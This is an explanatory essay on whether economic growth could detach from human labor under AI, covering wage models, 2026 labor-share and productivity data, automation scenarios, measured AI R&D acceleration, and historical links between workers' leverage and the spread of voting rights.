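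Another common reply is comparative advantage, which means that people can gain from trade by doing whatever they are relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour, one unit of compute can write 10 reports or cook 100 meals, and a person can write 1 report or cook 50 meals. If she cooks, she frees half a unit of compute, which can write 5 reports, so her hour is worth 5 reports or 50 meals. If AI then becomes ten times better at cooking, she does better writing reports, and her hour is worth 1 report or 100 meals.

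Her pay now buys 80 percent fewer reports but twice as many meals. However good AI gets, an hour's pay will buy at least what she could make in an hour herself. But she needs a kitchen and ingredients to cook, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that she can afford them. Barnett therefore seems right that we can infer little from comparative advantage about whether pay would cover the cost of living.

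Wages could also fall if land were not scarce. *wages under superintelligence*, a post on an online forum, argues that AI could use equipment so productively that human workers would be priced out of it. A building crew with an excavator earns much more than a crew with shovels. If an AI company offered more for the excavator, or for the steel and factory used to make it, the crew would have to match the price or dig by hand.

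Trammell and Korinek model an economy with one sector that uses only robots and another that uses workers and equipment. Wages rise only if technology for the human sector improves faster than α/(1−α) times the rate at which robots improve, where α is the exponent on equipment. If α is a third, that technology has to improve more than half as fast as robots do, and if it does not improve at all, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29 percent. The incentive to improve tools for human workers would remain but weaken as those workers became a smaller part of the economy.

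### Workers that companies can copy

In a Malthusian economy, higher pay led to more workers, which pushed pay back down to subsistence. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Investors build more AI workers as long as each earns more than it costs to own and run. Each new one lowers the pay of the rest, until pay only covers that cost. People doing the same work would earn the same amount.

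Technology did not affect the long-run wage in the Malthusian model, because people need about the same amount of food whatever the technology. It does affect the long-run pay of an AI worker, which depends on the price of hardware and electricity. In Hanson's model, computer prices halve every two years, and once machines do most jobs, wages fall at the same rate, while economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

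The adjustment could take years rather than the centuries that human populations needed. As with horses, if the number of people fell, the pay of those who remained would not rise, because investors could replace the missing workers with more machines.

Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for matching a human brain, and lasts five years. Each year, depreciation costs $3,000, interest at 5 percent costs $750, and a kilowatt of continuous power at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $880. Running around the clock, the AI worker costs about 53 cents an hour. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would average about $2.90 a day, not much more than the $2.50 that DeLong gives as the typical living standard before 1500. This calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that an hour of AI work is worth the same as an hour of human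 work.

But pay falls to running costs only if each additional AI worker adds less output than the one before. In Restrepo's model, the ten-thousandth unit of compute adds as much output as the first, so every unit keeps earning more than it costs, and its owners take the difference. Hanson assumes that each additional worker adds less. The exponents on his inputs add up to only 0.77, as if something fixed, such as land, accounted for the other 23 percent. That is more than four times the share of income that natural resources receive today. His conclusion could be right in the very long run, when land and energy limit output, but it is less convincing for the first decades after full automation.

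The pay of AI workers would go to their owners. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls AI "artificial labour" because it does the work of employees but can be accumulated and owned like a machine. This is the main difference from Malthus's workers, and it means that low wages need not make people poor. In Hanson's model, human consumption can rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of all capital. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about a conversation with Hanson, reports that he and its author agree on this. Machines would earn only enough to keep running, while the far fewer humans could live well above subsistence. But this describes the average person, and people who owned nothing could fall below that average.

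### Will people pay for human work?

Wages would not depend on the price of compute if customers insisted on a human being. A concert by a robot is a different product from a concert by a person, even if they sound identical. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows that a mild preference of this kind could be enough to keep labor's share high. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

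10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods he consumes and L the amount of human services. Machines can give him up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last, and only K can grow much. If L stays at 1, people spend 9 percent of their income on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Eventually everyone has so many machine-made goods that they would rather hear one more song from a human singer than double everything else they own.

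Trammell does not expect people to get all the goods they want and spend the rest of their income on work done by other people, mainly because companies keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Mongolians today spend almost none of it on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than 20 percent now, although it still tastes the same and has loyal customers. AI could invent new goods much faster than people have.

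Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even for free, and if machines made entertainment far better than anything available today, spending an evening at a human concert would mean missing that entertainment. Other things could also stay scarce and take a growing share of spending, such as beaches, land and weapons that are useful only if a country has more of them than its rivals. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages are only about half of that.

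*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on what customers want, from three studies with 1,025 people. Some participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and others said how much they would pay to play them. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single request to the same coding agent, with no chance to test or improve the game.

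In the first study, people were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Game developers, graphic designers and other professionals did better than amateurs but worse than the AI, which they had expected to beat by 17 cents. Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when they did, which was not a measurable difference. Buyers who were not told could not guess which games the AI had designed.

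This is good evidence that a label reading "made by a human" is not worth much on a computer game. But an AI wrote the code for the "human" games, so buyers may not have thought of them as very human. The evidence is weaker for childcare, sport or live music, where customers pay for a person's presence. People still watch chess between humans, although computers have played better for decades.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labor would stay scarce and wages could keep rising even when machines could technically do everything. But if AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges. If robots became good enough to pass for people, customers might not be able to tell whether a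 person or a machine was serving them.

Even a small lasting demand for human work could raise wages a great deal. Hanson considers an economy in which labor's share of income falls to 5 percent instead of zero, because only people can do some jobs. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages grow with it. Once output per person had grown a hundredfold, average pay would be about eight times today's, even though labor's share would have fallen from roughly 60 percent. Trammell expects human services won't keep labor's share from falling, but they could still keep the average wage high. Most of the money might go to a few star performers, though, as it often does in sport and music now.

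### Does labor's share fall all the way to zero?

Trammell's predictions about labor's share led to a dispute over how far it could fall. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, begins with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers to run them, so the rich pushed up wages when they accumulated capital, as in Allen's account of how the pause in British wage growth ended. In support, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States.

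If robots can run the machines, this protection disappears, and Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share of income will rise toward 100 percent. They expect almost everything to end up belonging to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise from 30 percent to 70 and stop there. For labor's share to reach zero, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, so that labor is worthless, or capital must keep growing forever. People will invest forever only if the return always covers their machines' loss in value and the reward they want for waiting. He suggests AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year because better models keep replacing it. With another 3 percent for waiting,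 machines would have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many there were.

Part of this reply is mistaken, because perfect substitution does not make labor worthless. In the first row of Restrepo's example, workers earn half of all income even though compute is a perfect substitute for them. Their share falls only as compute accumulates, so Albrecht's two routes to zero are the same.

The argument about obsolescence is also weaker than it looks, because falling prices can delay investment without stopping it for good. They make old machines lose value, but they also make new ones cheaper. Suppose a dollar's worth of hardware produces 25 cents a year but needs to earn 33 cents, so nobody buys it. If hardware gets 30 percent cheaper each year, then a year later the same equipment costs 70 cents, needs to earn only 23 cents, and is worth buying.

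Albrecht makes a stronger argument when he points out that returns may fall as machines accumulate, for instance because land is limited. Suppose the exponent on machines is 0.95 and an extra dollar of machinery at first earns 28.5 cents a year. If investors need 9 cents, they keep investing until the stock of machines has grown about ten-billion-fold. If they need 24 cents, they stop after it has grown 31-fold. If machines started out doing half of all work, labor's share would end at practically zero in the first case and about 3 percent in the second. Albrecht is therefore right that labor's share would not reach zero. But for it to stay at 30 percent, as he thinks possible, investment would have to stop almost as soon as it began, or some work would have to keep needing people.

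For most people it would make little difference whether labor's share ended at 3 percent or at zero, because nearly all income would come from property, which is much less evenly spread than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest figure recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent own no stock. Much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

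## Is growth detaching from human labor yet?

The most direct test would be to have half of all workers stop working and measure how much output fell, as in Restrepo's example. Nobody can run that experiment, so economists look for indirect signs, such as a fall in labor's share of income, output growing without people working more hours, or AI companies and their suppliers needing very little labor.

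Each of these signs can appear while growth still depends on human labor. By Allen's figures, labor's share of income fell during Engels' pause, when no British factory could run without workers. Output per hour has grown for two centuries, and production still requires people. Oil production needs few workers, but the rest of the economy still depends on labor. The signs would be more convincing together, especially if they lasted for years.

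### A record low for the labor share

Labor's share of the output of American nonfarm businesses was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In September, the bureau had estimated the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent. The first estimate for the first quarter, 54.1 percent, was already a record low, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

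Inflation seems to explain much of the fall in labor's share up to the second quarter. Labor's share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to that quarter, labor cost per unit rose by 1.4 percent and business prices rose by 4.7 percent, which together lowered labor's share by about 1.7 percentage points. If prices had risen by 2 percent, as in the year before, the same labor costs would have lowered it by only 0.3 points. This estimate is rough because pay might also have grown more slowly with less inflation. But profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies grew at an annual rate of 43 percent in the second quarter, the fastest since the second quarter of 2021, when prices were also rising quickly and few people used AI at work.

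Labor's share of income was falling long before companies began selling chatbots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found it fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. The paper also cites evidence that new kinds of work for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only half as fast over the next thirty years.

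Labor's share of US income depends on how it is measured. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), Commerce Department figures show 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. That measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Korinek and colleagues start their calculations from a labor share of 60 percent.

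The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes the self-employed, but it has to guess how much of their income is pay for work, so it assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. If they work a tenth of all hours and really earn half as much per hour, the true labor share would be about 2.6 points lower than the published figure, which is more than the share fell over the past year. A constant error would not affect the trend, though.

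The AI boom may distort the figures. Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of its research, that official statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the missing income is probably profit, so counting one year's worth would lower labor's share of income by about 0.15 points. Epoch AI thinks the statistics could understate growth by 2 points by 2028, and counting the missing income would then lower labor's share by about one point a year.

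### Hours and jobs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business output grew by 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked grew by only 0.2 percent. That gap is close to normal, so it is weak evidence of growth without labor. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Hours can also grow slowly because the population is aging or fewer immigrants are arriving.

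If growth were detaching from human labor, output per hour would have to grow unusually fast, and a single quarter is not enough to establish that. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The bureau later raised it to 4.9 percent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Over the year to that quarter, though, the increase was an ordinary 2.4 percent. Quarterly rates vary widely. In the business sector as a whole, the rate was −1.0 percent in early 2025 and 4.5 percent three months later.

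If AI were replacing people, employment should fall first in the occupations whose tasks it can do. Korinek and colleagues conclude that AI has so far had relatively muted effects on the labor market, even though its use has grown rapidly. They describe the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI as mixed.

Their own figures suggest why. They estimate, based on records of how people use AI, that it could affect about 14 percent of the tasks in the economy in mid-2026. The share is 22 percent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 1 percent in all others. They also assume that workers use AI about one time in ten when they do one of these tasks. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. Multiplying 14 percent by one tenth gives 1.4 percent of all work in the economy.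 Even if AI had replaced people in all of that work, the effect would be hard to see among ordinary changes in hiring.

AI is replacing people on some tasks. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The survey cannot show whether the coworker lost a job, had fewer hours or moved on to something else.

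### AI work is getting cheaper

If growth is detaching from human labor, the change may show up in prices before it shows up in jobs. Epoch AI tracked the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or computing ever fell. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two.

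Hardware accounts for little of this. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu reported, the same task gets only about 1.3 times cheaper in a year. The rest must come mostly from better models and software, which companies can copy at almost no cost. But the benchmarks consist of problems with clear answers, and most jobs also involve deciding what the problem is. Customers also move on to better models and give them longer tasks, so spending can rise while the price of a given level of performance collapses. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

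In Restrepo's model, pay eventually settles at the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, so the supply of compute matters as well as its price. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once if they used the most advanced models, and that the number would be in the billions with efficient open models.

An agent can run all day and night, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so 33 million agents would match the hours of about 145 million full-time workers, and 171 million agents would match about 750 million. The American workforce is about 165 million people. The comparison assumes that an hour from an agent is worth an hour from a person, which is true for some programming but not for work like plumbing. It also assumes that all the chips run agents and that people have enough suitable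 work for them, but companies use many of the chips for other things, such as training new models.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues modeled what different rates of progress would mean for the American economy by the start of 2030. Some of them work at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their results are scenarios, not measurements, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

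The model divides work into many small tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and AI affects only cognitive occupations. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much faster it makes the work, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
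| Part of those that AI does alone | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
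| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, output is almost a third higher than it would have been without AI, but labor's share of it falls by a quarter, so workers as a group earn about the same total. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

Growth would still depend on human labor even in this economy. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because growth is limited by the number of electricians, nurses and builders. Cognitive workers cannot quickly switch to those jobs, so their unemployment rate meanwhile reaches 17.9 percent. Under full automation, electricians' pay would lose this support.

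Much of the extreme result follows from the assumptions that AI goes from doing 1.4 percent of the economy's work to 30 percent in three and a half years, and that no new kinds of work appear for people. But the model also leaves out robots and some of the ways AI research could speed up automation, so a fast scenario could be faster still. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its products will matter a great deal, but the range of scenarios is wide enough to include the views of economists who expect very little. When the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

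Almost all the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so today's muted labor market fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one. Telling them apart will probably take another year or two of data.

### AI research

AI research is where growth could first stop depending on people, because a model that speeds up research helps make a better model, which can speed it up again. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for this feedback inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

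METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

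METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI added the other 0.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

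Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. That goes well beyond METR's measurements, which covered progress at one company on tasks with clear answers.

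Other measures of the speed-up also have problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Experiments comparing programmers with and without AI might settle the question, but METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiments would understate its effect.

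Research can also speed up while still depending on people. Machine spinning made hand-loom weavers more valuable for a while, and people who choose AI experiments or judge their results may be in a similar position now. If progress continued while the number of human researchers fell, that would be much stronger evidence of detachment.

Replacing the researchers might not remove every limit either. Trammell, in work for Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing up problems, coordinating work and combining results could still hold back millions of virtual researchers. Faster AI research would also take time to reach the rest of the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because most research still needs physical work such as running experiments. They consider this a lower bound, since their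 model omits some of the feedback from better AI to more research.

### The labor behind AI

An AI sector that needed almost no people would be slow to show up in national statistics. Suppose AI services were 2 percent of the economy and 29 percent of their value went to workers, compared with 53 percent everywhere else. The national labor share would be only about half a point lower than without AI.

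One proposal is therefore to measure the labor share of AI directly, along its entire supply chain. The AI sector would include everything AI systems do themselves, whether in software or through robots. For growth to escape the limits of human labor, this sector would have to become most of the economy, and its whole supply chain would have to need very little labor. Many people already track the growth of AI, but far fewer track the labor in its supply chain.

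The calculation starts with what customers pay for AI services and follows the money back through each supplier, separating workers' pay from profits and other income at each stage. The table uses made-up numbers for $100 of AI services.

| Stage | Income earned at this stage | Part paid to workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $30 | $12 |
| Chip designer | $30 | $3 |
| Chip factories and their equipment | $20 | $5 |
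| Building and running data centers | $12 | $7 |
| Electricity | $8 | $2 |
| Total | $100 | $29 |

The chip designer in this example pays only a tenth of its income to workers, but the whole chain pays 29 percent. Looking only at the most profitable company would make AI seem far less dependent on workers than it is.

Profits can also distort the total. If competition forced the chip designer to give up $20 of profit, customers would pay $80 for the same services, and labor's share would rise from 29 percent to 36 without anyone working an extra hour. Measuring the hours people work per unit of AI work would be a useful check. Rapid growth complicates the picture too, because companies have to build many data centers before they can sell the output, so the chain may look more dependent on construction workers during a boom than it would later.

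A low labor share of income would also not prove that people had become unnecessary. If people were still needed for a few bottleneck tasks, the share would eventually rise again. A share that kept falling while AI's output multiplied would be better evidence.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the whole chain, but some of the pieces exist. Epoch AI has followed chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how a disruption in Taiwan would affect the American and Chinese economies. It also traced Nvidia's supply chain to find income missing from American statistics. A labor estimate could use similar tables, with figures for pay in each industry and country. The hardest labor to count may be that of customers' employees who check and correct what AI systems produce, because the statistics record them as lawyers, accountants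 or programmers.

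## Did being needed as workers give ordinary people political power?

Historically, workers gained political power mainly when they could leave, strike, riot or refuse to fight. Landlords, slave owners and dictators have all depended on workers without giving them any say. The vote did spread to most adults in rich countries during the two centuries in which growth depended on human labor, perhaps because employers and governments needed ordinary people's work. If that need were the whole explanation, AI that replaced workers could also remove the main reason for democracy.

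A group's leverage is what it can obtain because others would lose if it withheld its work, taxes, service or obedience. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers for nearly all their income, but those workers had little leverage because planters used violence to make them work and to stop them from leaving.

### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The Black Death made workers scarce across most of Europe between 1346 and 1353. In England, wages rose even though a 1351 law capped them. Serfdom, under which peasants owed their lord unpaid work and could not leave without permission, declined there and in most of western Europe. But in much of eastern Europe, lords made serfdom stricter over the following centuries, which historians call the Second Serfdom.

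The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers gave lords a reason to use force. He thought landowners turned to serfdom where land was plentiful and free workers would have been expensive, as Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) explains. In the worked example of a Malthusian economy, a plague that halved the population cut total rent from 50 to 35, but landlords who could have held the wage at its old level by force would have kept about 46. Where workers were plentiful, the wage was already close to subsistence, so force would have gained the lords little.

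Domar's theory fits Russia and the American South, but it also predicts that serfdom would return in England, which did not happen. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out that western and eastern Europe lost similar shares of their people, yet serfdom declined in the west and grew stronger in the east. He concluded that the number of workers per acre did not determine the outcome, and he explained the difference by the balance of power between lords and peasant communities. Other historians thought the scarcity of workers had weakened serfdom, because a peasant who ran away could now find an empty farm or a job in a town workshop.

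*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the two effects of labor scarcity in one model. An employer can pay for "guns," meaning anything that makes a worker accept terms he would otherwise refuse. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less effective. Fewer workers lead to more coercion only if the first effect is larger.

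Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a peasant's work is worth 10 to his lord and that he could get 6 elsewhere. The lord gains at most 4 by holding him. After a plague the work is worth 15. If the nearest town is far away and the peasant could get only 7, the lord's maximum gain from holding him rises to 8, and the lord hires more guards. If towns and neighboring lords would pay the peasant 13, that gain falls to 2.

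*Contagious Coercion* (2023) applies this explanation to Europe. In its model, jobs in towns can limit what rural landlords can impose. But lords could also restrict peasants' options elsewhere. Russia's law code of 1649, for example, let them recover runaway serfs no matter how long ago the serfs had fled. Lords with enough political power could therefore create the condition for coercion themselves, which is close to Brenner's argument.

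Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that force works better in industries where workers don't have to invest in skills or arrangements specific to one employer. An overseer can see whether a field hand is digging, but it is harder to force someone to learn a difficult job well. This is one reason to expect that workers had more leverage in an industrial economy than on a medieval estate, even when industrial workers were less scarce.

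### Why an elite might give away votes

It is puzzling that rich men in parliaments extended the vote, because voters who own little can tax people who own a lot. The rich could have bought off protesters with money and kept control. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains their choice as a commitment problem, which arises when people can't make a believable promise because they will later be free to break it. Protesters are dangerous only now and then, so a promise of help made during a riot is worth little if the rich can cancel it once the crowds have gone home.

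In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot revolt, and the rich make no transfers to them. In an occasional crisis, the poor could seize the economy, though this would destroy part of it. The rich can then offer transfers while keeping power, or extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes from then on.

Suppose that four fifths of households are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rest earn 300, so the average is 100. Taxes cannot exceed 40 percent, because above that people would switch to work the government cannot tax. At the highest tax, each poor household pays 20 and gets 40 back, leaving it with 70. A revolt would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the poor, giving each poor household 62.5. The table shows a poor household's average yearly income under each offer. The average starts in a crisis and counts each year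 as worth 10 percent less than the one before.

| Offer to the poor | Average income | Better than revolt (62.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | No |
| Transfers in crisis years, with crises one year in ten | 54 | No |
| Transfers in crisis years, with crises seven years in ten | 65 | Yes |
| The vote | 70 | Yes |

If crises are rare, temporary transfers are not enough to prevent a revolution, so the rich extend the vote to the poor. Doing so reduces the income of the rich from 300 to 220, but a revolution would leave them with nothing. If crises are common, the poor can rely on being paid again soon, so transfers are enough and the rich keep control. In this example, transfers become enough when crises occur in about 58 percent of years.

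The model therefore predicts that people with constant leverage may get benefits instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the best-organized labor movement in Europe. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s partly to head off revolution. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled many rural votes. Germany became a democracy only in 1919, after military defeat and amid revolution.

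In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which does not include strikes, the poor get the vote because they could overthrow the government. The rich would give way just as readily if the poor did no work but could still revolt. Industry matters indirectly, for example by gathering people in cities where they can organize. If the model is right, replacing workers with machines would not by itself end the pressure on rulers, but machines that could put down a revolt would.

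### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's first big extension of the vote followed two decades of unrest. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." A politician trying to persuade nervous landowners would have said this whether or not he believed it, so the quotation is weak evidence of his motives.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found a better test in the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm laborers that began in Kent in August 1830. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform, because Grey called it to get a larger majority after the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the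 244 English constituencies. Where there had been more riots, the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, won more seats than they had in 1830.

Riots might have broken out in places that were already turning toward reform. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the unrest began, to predict how many riots each place had, because the unrest spread along the roads from there. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. By their simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains. Other methods gave effects two to five times as large. The largest of these would explain more than all of the gains, which is possible only if something else was pushing voters the other way, so the lower estimates are easier to believe.

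Fear seems to have worked differently inside Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the Reform Bill's one-vote victory in March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but violence in the countryside had none. Some members also supported reform because their counties would gain seats. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Africa.

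The farm laborers who rioted did not get the vote, and the Whig government put down their riots by force. The Act gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to some of the larger tenant farmers, which raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly because, as they note, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a commitment in the model. They suggest adding a middle class, in which case the elite might have extended the vote to win the middle class's loyalty and keep it from joining the poor.

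Another possibility is that the elite wanted reform because they stood to gain from it. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with favors. Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 60 always support the same party and 40 could go either way. A politician has £100, enough to build a sewer worth £1.50 to everyone, but he does better by giving £2.50 to each of the 40 undecided voters. If the town has 1,000 voters, 400 of them undecided, the same money gives each only 25 pence, so he does better by building the sewer. The 60 loyal voters in the original electorate, who got nothing before, now get a sewer, so a majority of the old voters gain from extending the vote.

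British towns badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for water, drains and paved roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite extended the vote as a promise to help the poor.

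Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that the threat of violence helped, and they present their explanation as an addition. It fits what happened after the 1832 reform better than fear of revolution does. The later reforms seem closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's account. The 1867 Act followed a bad recession and a riot in Hyde Park, and it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Another Act nearly doubled it again in 1884. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the government introduced state pensions and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. But the pensions and insurance came more than twenty years after most men had the vote, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the new voters raise taxes at once.

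Some historians attribute the 1867 Reform Act to competition between parties. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader, first opposed a modest reform and then passed a bolder one. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the countryside, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Disraeli may have hoped the new voters would be grateful, but the act looks more like an attempt to control a change he thought he could not stop.

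### Employers who wanted educated workers

Workers can also benefit from being needed without threatening anyone. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that industrialists supported public schools because their machines were worth more when workers could read instructions and do arithmetic. Galor and Weil's theory explained why parents might want more schooling for their children, and this one explains why the rich might have paid for it.

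The argument depends on skills belonging to the people who learn them. An employer can put a hundred looms in one building, but he cannot give one worker a hundred people's education, because each additional year of school adds less skill than the last. Capital owners therefore do best if many people get some schooling. Poor families cannot borrow against their children's future wages to pay for it, and a single employer will not pay because the workers he teaches can leave. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who built schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit." Taxes solve this by making all employers pay.

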